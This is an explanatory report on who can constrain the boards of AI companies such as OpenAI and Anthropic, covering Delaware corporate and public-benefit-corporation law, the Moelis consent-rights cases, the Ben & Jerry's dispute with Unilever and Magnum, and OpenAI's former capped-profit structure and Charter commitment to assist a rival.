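# Who can constrain an AI company's board: investor agreements, profit caps and mission guardians

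## How investors, special shareholders and courts can constrain a company board

Corporate governance is the set of rules for who runs a company and who can overrule them. At most American companies, investors buy shares, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires a chief executive. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have raised billions of dollars from investors, but both also give people outside the investors' control a say over how much profit to give up for a public mission. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has that role. At Anthropic, it belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such people mission guardians and describe them as agents without principals, though a large enough majority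 of Anthropic's stockholders can dismiss theirs.

These arrangements matter most when a board wants to do something drastic. The directors of an AI company might decide that a new system is too dangerous to release, or that a competitor must not reach some capability first, and act on that belief in ways that seriously harm their investors or the competitor. Whether anyone could restrain them depends on who can order such a step, block it, reverse it or sue over it. Both companies are Delaware corporations, so the answer starts with Delaware law.

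### Directors, stockholders and the charter

By default, section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* gives the board the power to manage the company's business and affairs, or direct others who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of stock and their voting rights. Bylaws rank below the charter and cover matters such as meetings and officers. A company can also make contracts that limit what its board may do, though how far those contracts bind has long been disputed in the Delaware courts.

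Stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any of them between elections, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, so that only some seats come up for election each year, stockholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter allows removal without cause. By default, stockholders cannot give the board instructions. A majority holder who wants the company to buy a rival or shelve a product has to persuade the directors or replace them.

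A board can act faster than its directors can be replaced. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. So on a board of seven, three directors can bind the company at a meeting that only four attend. The directors can also act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing.

A charter can change most of these arrangements. Under Section 141(a), it can even give management powers to someone other than the board, who then also takes on the duties that come with them.

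### Four levers over a board

People outside a company's board can influence it in four ways: by choosing the directors, holding consent rights, controlling money or supplies, and going to court.

Choosing directors is the most powerful of these, and this power need not be proportional to investment. Under section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a charter can create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. Under section 141(d), it can give one class the right to elect particular directors, and can give some directors more votes than others. A share that pays no dividend can therefore carry the right to appoint most of a board, which is how a trust or foundation can control a company that others funded. Only the class that elects these directors can vote to remove them without cause. It cannot simply command them, however, because directors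 owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, regardless of who appointed them.

A consent right is a veto over a listed kind of decision. Goosehead Insurance, a listed company with no connection to AI, had a fairly typical set, described in detail by Laster (2026) in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*. As long as the founders and their fellow holders kept at least 10% of the shares, the company needed their approval for any merger, any purchase or sale worth more than 15% of its total assets, and most share issues above $50 million. It also needed their approval to enter a material new line of business, amend the charter or bylaws, or hire or dismiss senior officers. Holders of such rights can block a merger with a rival but cannot force one, and nothing on Goosehead's list clearly covers a decision to delay a product.

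Those who control a company's money or supplies can constrain its board without any legal right over it. Fried and Reiter collect the arguments of scholars who expect mission guardians to give way to anyone the company cannot do without, whether investors who pay in stages, large technology partners, a valuable founder or employees who hold shares. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and soon reinstated him. *Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the reversal to two parties that had no vote on the nonprofit's board: Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

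Lawsuits are slower, and only certain people can bring them. A stockholder can sue to protect their own rights or bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A derivative plaintiff must normally ask the board to act first, or show why asking would be futile. Section 124, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, allows three parties to challenge acts beyond a company's legal powers. A stockholder may ask a court to halt the act, the company may recover its losses from the responsible directors, and the state's Attorney General may seek to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company. The section does not include competitors or members of the public. A rival harmed by another company's decision has to sue under other law, such as antitrust or contract.

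### Contracts that tie a board's hands

Until 2024, many lawyers assumed that a company could grant consent rights by contract as freely as by charter. A case involving Moelis & Company, an investment bank, undermined that assumption. The day before the bank's shares began trading, its founder, Ken Moelis, signed an agreement with the company that required the board to get his written consent before taking eighteen categories of action. The agreement also required the board to help keep his nominees in a majority of its seats, even if his share of the votes fell below half, as it later did. A pension fund that owned stock in the company sued.

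The company argued that all contracts restrict a board. An exclusive supply contract prevents it from buying elsewhere, and a loan agreement may penalise it for paying a dividend, yet both are accepted as lawful. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, rejected the comparison because the Moelis agreement accompanied no commercial deal, the board could not end it, and its function was to settle who governed the company. The agreement was therefore subject to section 141(a) and to a test from a 1956 case, *Abercrombie v. Davies*, under which an arrangement is invalid if it stops directors, in a very substantial way, from using their own best judgment on management. The eighteen consent requirements, taken together, failed this test, as did the terms that made the board recommend Moelis's candidates, fill vacancies with them and keep to no more than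 eleven seats. The terms that only let him put forward candidates survived. The judge observed that Moelis could have had most of what he wanted by writing it into the charter.

Delaware's legislature responded the same year with *SB313*, which added section 122(18) to the code. A company may now promise current or prospective stockholders that it will not take specified actions, that it will take them only with someone's consent, or that its board will act in a particular way. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return. The company is not bound by a term that contradicts its charter or that would be illegal even in a charter. But a term is not invalid merely because the charter or the statute gives the board power over the matter. If the company breaks its promise, the other side has ordinary contract remedies.

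An AI company's board can validly promise an investor that the company will not merge, or even suspend development, without the investor's consent. But the charter ranks above the contract, so an investor's contract cannot override powers that the charter gives to a mission guardian. Working out who would prevail in a dispute therefore requires reading both documents.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued nine years after the agreement, which was too late. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the consent rights were valid. The court classed the terms as voidable at worst, because the company could lawfully have reached the same result through its charter. A voidable term stands unless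 someone challenges it successfully and in time, whereas a void term never has any force, however late the challenge. In May 2026 the court applied the same reasoning to a similar agreement in *Wagner v. BRP Group*. Stockholders will now struggle to challenge old agreements of this kind.

These cases continued under the old law because section 122(18) did not apply to suits already pending. Another such case, Goosehead's, ended in a settlement that Laster approved in June 2026. The founders kept a shorter list of consent rights, and the board may now act without their approval if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties make this necessary. Section 122(18) does not require this exception, so a company that wants one has to negotiate for it.

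The legislature has not changed the provision since. The latest changes to Delaware's corporation law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, amended only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

### What directors owe, and how closely courts look

Directors owe two fiduciary duties, care and loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for general readers, says the duty of care requires directors to consider the information material to a decision and review it critically, and that courts intervene only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and not use their position for personal gain. A charter may free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not from liability for breaching the duty of loyalty.

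The business judgment rule limits how far courts will enforce these duties. If most of the directors had no conflict of interest, and the board acted with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, however badly it turned out. The rule covers long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives. It gives a board wide discretion, and people who lose out from a decision can find it very hard to undo. In one recent Delaware case, three directors had suspended and then dismissed a chief executive. By the time of trial, nobody disputed that they had the legal power to do so. The chief executive had to prove his claim that they had acted in bad faith, and he failed to do so.

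Conflicts of interest weaken this protection, which could matter in AI, where a director may well hold shares in another company in the field. Delaware relaxed these rules too when it rewrote section 144 in March 2025. A transaction with a company in which some directors have an interest is now safe from challenge on that ground if the disinterested directors know the material facts and approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by disinterested stockholders, or proof that the terms were fair, has the same effect. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on February 27, 2026, according to Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review*. Under the first ruling on the new law, *Ayers v. Foley*, derivative plaintiffs must overcome both the new protections and the old requirement to go to the board first, which National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced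 Director Safeguards* (2026) calls "interconnected hurdles."

### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit to promote. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't set the weight of each, so a board may give up a lot of profit for its mission or only a little.

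The duty is deliberately hard to enforce. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself give them a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who balances the interests badly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so a charter that excuses carelessness will usually excuse that failure too. Directors also owe no duty to the people the mission is meant to help, so a member of the public who believes an AI company has betrayed its purpose has no claim under section 365.

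Under Section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if the plaintiffs together hold at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of outstanding shares and shares with a market value of $2 million.

If a private PBC is worth $500 billion and its shares are of roughly equal value, a 2% stake is worth about $10 billion, which only a handful of large investors could afford. Once the company lists, $2 million of stock is enough, because that is less than 2% of any listed company worth more than $100 million. A stock market listing therefore allows far more people to bring this kind of suit. An investor may complain that the board sacrificed too much profit, or a mission-minded stockholder that it sacrificed too little. Both would still face the lenient standard of section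 365.

The 2% threshold applies only to claims about balancing. A stockholder who alleges that directors enriched themselves or ignored the charter does not need to meet it.

### Four decisions to test a board

"Drastic step" covers too many different things to allow a single answer. Four decisions, which recur throughout, separate the legal problems:

- **A. Hold back one's own AI.** The board stops training a model, or withholds a finished one, at great cost to the company.
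- **B. Merge with or assist a rival.** The company combines with a competitor, or stops competing and helps the competitor instead.
- **C. Put lawful pressure on rivals.** The company refuses to supply them, buys them, or campaigns for binding limits on the whole industry.
- **D. Interfere with rivals unlawfully.** The company disrupts a competitor's work by means that break the law.

Under the default rules, decision A belongs to the board alone. It is a choice about products and spending that needs no stockholder vote, and the business judgment rule protects it. At an ordinary corporation, a plaintiff could at least argue that the directors had abandoned the stockholders' interests. That argument is weaker at a public benefit corporation (PBC), where directors may weigh the public benefit against those interests, provided they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. The practical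 threats to decision A are a consent right that covers it and a partner or investor who responds by withdrawing money or computing power.

The constraints on Decision B depend on its form. A merger generally needs a stockholder vote as well as the board's approval, and consent rights cover mergers more often than any other decision. Help that stops short of a merger may need neither a stockholder vote nor consent from the holders of those rights. Section 122 gives every Delaware corporation the power to join others in any venture it could carry on alone, even if that means sharing control, and to renounce business opportunities in advance. Directors must still use these powers in keeping with their duties, but a board that wanted to assist a rival could do so more easily by contract than by merger.

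Most forms of decision C are also within the board's ordinary authority, though a large acquisition may trigger a consent right and a refusal to supply may breach a contract. The restriction to lawful acts matters because pressure on a competitor can become an antitrust violation, and a board that misjudges where the line falls has moved towards decision D.

### Why a mission does not excuse lawbreaking

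Decision D differs from the others because the business judgment rule does not protect it. Section 102 of the Delaware Code allows a charter to state the company's purpose as "any lawful act or activity". On that basis, the State of Delaware's guide explains that directors' loyalty begins with keeping the company within its charter, which typically permits lawful business by lawful means. Directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law are therefore disloyal to it, even if doing so would be profitable.

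The guide discusses lawbreaking for profit, but its reasoning also gives directors no exception for breaking the law to prevent a catastrophe, because it rests on what the corporation may do, not on the directors' motives. PBC law makes no exception either. A PBC remains subject to the rest of the corporation statute, and section 365 governs how its directors weigh interests when they choose among actions open to the company. A public benefit in the charter does not permit the company to act unlawfully.

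The best-known case in this line is *Massey Energy*, from 2011. Massey was a coal company with a reputation for deliberately disregarding safety rules, and it had already settled one stockholder suit over its board's conduct. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 miners, as Quimbee's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* recounts. Stockholders claimed that the directors had failed in their duty to oversee the company. The judge, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine, thought those claims were likely to survive a motion to dismiss but would be hard to win. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* explains that the plaintiffs would have had to prove that independent directors knowingly failed to supervise. Delaware judges have called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

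That difficulty would shrink in a case of decision D. Massey's directors were accused of letting violations happen, and the dispute was over what they knew. If a board voted to interfere unlawfully with a rival, the vote itself would prove the directors' knowledge, assuming they understood that the plan was illegal. They could not rely on a charter clause that excuses carelessness. Section 145 also limits the company's power to cover their costs. In a criminal case, it may reimburse a director who loses only if the director acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Controlling stockholders could also still be liable for damages, since the protection that section 144 now gives them excludes knowing violations of law. These rules deter directors who expect to be found out, but to stop the act beforehand, a stockholder or the Attorney General would have to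 learn of it in time to go to court.

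## Ben and Jerry's: independent directors who overrode the owner

According to Fried and Reiter, the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was the only company before OpenAI to combine outside investors with mission guardians who could override them. From 2000, a board that chose most of its own members shared control with the company's sole owner, the consumer goods group Unilever. For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. Then in 2021 the board tried to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and parts of the resulting dispute are still in court.

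### How the 2000 agreement divided power

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and buyers became interested. Unilever won with an offer of $43.60 a share, the price in the merger agreement that Cohen later filed in court (*Declaration of Ben Cohen*, 2022).

To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to limits on its control. Ben & Jerry's became a close corporation, whose owners can restrict the board's powers or abolish the board under Vermont law. Its board kept only the powers listed in the agreements. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to.

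The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's "historical social mission" and for the integrity of its brand. The board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged the step inconsistent with the brand's integrity. It also decided where the company's charitable donations went. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else. It appointed the chief executive after consulting the board, and directed the staff through the chief executive.

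These terms had no expiry date. Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief the charity filed jointly with the independent directors, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the deal: "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors say the board used its powers to keep a Vermont factory open, resist cheaper ingredients and exclude genetically modified ones.

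### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger's company had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, under a licence that also covered land beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales there. In July 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements, and that October an amendment limited the licence to the State of Israel. Zinger kept selling in both places. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location.

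On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections, but the directors said in their brief that Unilever supported the decision at first. Unilever did not want to leave Israel altogether. Against the board's wishes, the Ben & Jerry's chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board then told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position.

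More than thirty US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six of these states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued for breach of contract, consumers brought class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott.

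In June 2022, six months before the licence was due to expire, Unilever settled with Zinger. Unilever gave him the rights he needed to run the business himself, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories indefinitely. The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed, and asked a court to block the deal. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed, Fortune (2022) reported.

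### From settlement to spin-off

The two sides settled in December 2022, before any court had decided whether the transfer broke the merger agreement. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably refuse. Unilever later agreed to spend a further $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

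In November 2024 the board sued again. It claimed that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked public statements about Gaza, and later that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of President Trump and removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that the chief executive had resigned. An arbitrator had already sided with Unilever on one point, finding in March 2024 that it had acted reasonably in refusing Mittal's first choice of recipients. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees had resisted oversight.

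Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. As it took over, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and only the two linked to the owners remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

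The former directors challenged these changes in their existing lawsuit but have had little success so far. On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), the directors can still pursue two claims over missed payments, of $2.5 million and $2 million, and a challenge to the new eligibility rules for directors. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. Mittal is separately suing both companies for defamation in San Francisco, and the companies have asked the court to dismiss that case too. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

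### The limits of partial control

The August ruling depended on who may enforce a guardian's rights. Castel held that neither the independent directors nor the Foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, quotes the judge as saying that the board's powers are "limited and outlined exhaustively" and do not include the power to bring such a suit. Castel acknowledged a tension between this limit and the authority that the agreement gives the board. In practice, the owner controls the company's claims against the owner. A derivative suit could not solve this problem, because such suits normally need a stockholder to bring them and the owner was the only stockholder.

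The board was also weak outside court. It could refuse to renew a licence, but the chief executive controlled the company's website and staff, and Unilever had the means to transfer the business to Zinger. The refusal would take effect only after seventeen months, which gave Unilever plenty of time to arrange the transfer.

Even so, the board's limited powers were enough to do lasting damage, because Unilever could reverse the licence decision but not its announcement. In March 2025, almost three years after the deal with Zinger, Unilever told a court that it or Ben & Jerry's was still on at least nine states' boycott lists.

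This decision most resembles test decision A, holding back one's own product. A guardian who could veto the release of an AI system would have the same weakness if someone else at the company could license the system to another firm. The Ben & Jerry's board mostly could not have made decisions B, C or D. It could withhold a trademark from a business partner, but it had no authority to merge with or buy a competitor, and no staff or budget of its own to interfere with one.

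### The "double trouble" argument

Fried and Reiter use the case to support a general theory that mission guardians may do too much as well as too little. They reason that a company can reward directors for raising profits, but a goal such as benefiting society is too open-ended to reward in the same way. If guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can replace them for pursuing the goal badly. At worst, they cause "double trouble", harming investors while bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop certain sales, but the seller ended up with permanent rights in place of a licence that was about to expire.

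The harm to investors is real, but its size is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value within a very short period. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall has a headline that attributes it to commodity prices. New York did not announce its sale until October, and the states together held less than 1% of the company.

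Other events that Fried and Reiter connect with the dispute also have rival explanations. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed bid for the drug maker GSK's consumer health business. The spin-off covered all of Unilever's ice cream, including brands much larger than Ben & Jerry's, and van den Hoek (2025) describes it as part of a wider growth plan. Fried and Reiter say only that wanting to escape the directors may have been part of the motive. They also say that the spin-off protects Unilever from any further harm by the directors, but Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum and so remains partly exposed.

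Whether the guardians defeated their own mission depends partly on what that mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not include taking a position on Israel, because the founding documents stressed matters such as sustainability and called the mission "nonpartisan". The directors reply that the company had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it. The directors failed if they mainly wanted to stop the sales, but the result was mixed if they cared more about taking a public stand, which Fried and Reiter accept as possible. They also won money for Palestinian farmers. Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights, and if that deal broke the merger agreement, the owner deserves much of the blame for the outcome. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

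The theory rests on Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the first two had guardians whom investors could not dismiss, and both went through a public crisis. OpenAI's was the brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic has had no comparable crisis. Two cases show that double trouble can happen, but they are too few to show how often to expect it, especially as one of the two arrangements worked for two decades first. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose to install guardians whom investors cannot remove, but they do not claim that guardians always fail.

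### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Some well-known companies with both outside investors and self-appointed controllers have avoided such conflicts. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and picks all of the company's directors. At the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, a foundation appoints most of the board.

Fried and Reiter leave Hershey and Novo Nordisk out of their sample because both companies' controllers need profits. The Hershey Trust exists to fund a school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they let Hershey's directors put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must give the company a stable base and support medical research, hospital work and humanitarian causes, and most of this work requires steady dividends. Trustees may still have preferences that other stockholders do not share, but any conflict is unlikely to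 be severe.

The comparison suggests that the danger to investors comes from combining self-appointed guardians with a mission that can require large losses, not from self-appointment alone. But excluding Hershey, Novo Nordisk and similar Danish companies also makes the record of guardians look worse. With them included, crises would be much rarer, though they are weak evidence of how guardians behave when their mission and profit conflict.

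### The opposite criticism

Most critics of guardians expect them to do too little, because guardians gain nothing personally from resisting the people the company depends on. *Developments in the Law* calls the likely result "amoral drift" towards profit. Fried and Reiter quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who describe the influence of such directors as "largely symbolic".

Ben & Jerry's supports this criticism as well, though its directors lacked power more than determination. After 2021 the owner won on nearly every important point and eventually left the board with no independent directors. According to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026), Cohen told reporters in June 2026 that Magnum was destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum replied that the brand remains a "bold voice for social justice".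 *Magnum owns Ben & Jerry’s* (Bronner, Bronner and Gellert, 2026) agrees with Cohen that the owner is destroying what made the company valuable.

Stronger powers would have made the independent directors harder to override, but could also have let them do more damage to the owner. Fried and Reiter also see a problem in the AI industry that stronger powers at a single company would not solve. If only one or two companies have guardians, competitors without them will rush to take up whatever profitable work the guardians stop.

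## OpenAI's capped returns for investors, 2019 to 2025

At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever owned all the profits, so it bore the cost of whatever the independent directors stopped. OpenAI also put a mission guardian above its investors, but from 2019 to 2025 it capped their returns. The stated aim was to pass most of the value to the public if the company became hugely successful. Such a cap also reduces what investors gain from a risky race, so it might make a board's restraint easier for them to accept.

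### A company with no duty to make a profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million in donations, but it soon needed far more. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's Attorney General. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold a share of the profits. OpenAI Global, LLC later replaced the partnership. The nonprofit controlled the business throughout.

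OpenAI (2019) announced that every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the business's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The Charter is a 2018 statement of principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation. It commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

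The later company's operating agreement, the contract that set its owners' rights, put the mission and the OpenAI Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The company might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all its cash in research. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was uncertain what role money would play once AGI existed. An investor who sued over the board's decision to hold back a product would have had to overcome these terms.

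OpenAI also restricted who could decide on payouts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors or employees.

Employees had little legal leverage. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a related company whose members were largely employees, barred members from selling their interests without consent. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims or lose all their units.

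### The caps and the order of payment

In the first funding round, OpenAI capped each investor's return at 100 times the investment. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* gives the example of someone who put in $10 million and could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits had come to $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would have gone to the nonprofit.

According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, profits were to go first to the earliest investors and employees, up to their caps, then to Microsoft under a separate profit-sharing arrangement, and the nonprofit would receive whatever remained. This is a market research firm's rough outline, and OpenAI never published the full terms. The nonprofit also held a capped stake, received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the partnership.

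Fortune (2019) reported that the multiple of 100 applied only to the first round, which did not include Microsoft. OpenAI expected to offer lower caps as it made progress and investors took less risk. In STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a recorded talk at Stanford, an OpenAI insider confirmed that the earlier someone joined, the higher their cap was. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online collection of evidence.

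The same collection cites reports in The Information and The Economist that OpenAI had changed the rules to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 would pass 200 in four years and 600 in ten. The change would have steadily weakened the caps, but OpenAI abolished them before it could have much effect.

### How a cap can make restraint more attractive

Suppose an AI company can keep racing its competitors or take a safer, less profitable course. Racing gives investors a 10% chance of 1,000 times their stake and a 90% chance of nothing. The safer course gives them 12 times their stake for certain. Without a cap, racing returns 100 times the stake on average (10% of 1,000), so investors who care only about average returns will want to race. If a cap limits returns to 100 times the stake, racing returns only 10 times on average, and they do better from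 the safer course.

The result depends on the level of the cap:

| Cap (multiple of stake) | Average value of racing | Value of restraint | What investors prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 | Racing |
| 144 | 14.4 | 12 | Racing |
| 120 | 12 | 12 | Indifferent |
| 100 | 10 | 12 | Restraint |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | Restraint |

For a cap that lies between the two payoffs, investors prefer restraint if the cap is below the certain return divided by the chance of success, which here is 12 divided by 0.1, or 120. The reported 20% annual rise would have taken a cap of 100 to 120 in one year and to 144 in two, when investors would again prefer to race. However, a rising cap also helps a board that wants to pause, because investors who expect to reach their cap lose less from a delay if the cap keeps growing while they wait.

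The example assumes that restraint earns investors a high return. If it returned only 5 times their stake, racing under a cap of 100 times would still be worth twice as much, and investors would prefer restraint only if the cap fell below 50 times.

### What a cap does not change

A cap far above any likely return has no effect. Suppose racing offers a 50% chance of returning 40 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 20 times the investment with or without a cap of 100 times, which is better than a certain return of 12 times. So high a cap would have mattered even less to later investors in OpenAI. Someone who invested at the company's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion would have made 100 times their money only if OpenAI became worth $15.7 trillion, ignoring dilution. They would have reached a cap of nine times at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

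A cap on returns does not change investors' voting rights. OpenAI's investors lacked control because the nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the business, and they would have lacked it without caps too. Investors with capped returns could still refuse to fund the next round.

At OpenAI, profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the business. In the example, if every investor had a cap of 100, restraint would leave the nonprofit with nothing, since 12 is below the cap. Racing would give it a 10% chance of 900, worth 90 on average. The cap would therefore have moved most of the financial reward for racing from the investors to the nonprofit guarding the mission. The nonprofit's directors could not keep this money and had a legal duty to put the mission first, so they had less temptation to race than an owner would. But they could still have chosen to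 race if they saw more money as a way to do more good.

### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter addresses the danger of a race more directly. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

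This is a version of test decision B, assisting a rival. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing. Investors had agreed in writing to put the OpenAI Charter first, so they would have struggled to sue if OpenAI had honoured this promise.

Forcing OpenAI to honour this commitment would have been harder. A rival had no contract to enforce unless OpenAI had already signed one of the case-by-case agreements. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, were in a stronger legal position. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and advocacy groups, set out the reasoning in a letter to both officials. The operating agreement bound the business to the OpenAI Charter, the nonprofit's board managed the business, and the attorneys general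 could hold that board to its duties. But they would have had to prove that a particular rival was value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI. The Charter defines none of these terms precisely, so a board that wanted to keep competing could have disputed whether the rival met any of them.

The promise became less secure when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Delaware News (2025) lists the state's conditions for not objecting, including that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) would use the OpenAI Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the PBC to publish the Charter, and describes it as setting out the principles the company will use. A San Francisco court decides disputes, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California could readily sue if OpenAI stopped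 publishing the Charter, but it would be much harder to get an order to assist a competitor, because the agreement mentions only publication and principles.

Not For Private Gain welcomed these terms as a renewed commitment. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) noted that OpenAI had left the promise out of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have legally bound the company. The campaign asked OpenAI to publish any plans for carrying out the promise.

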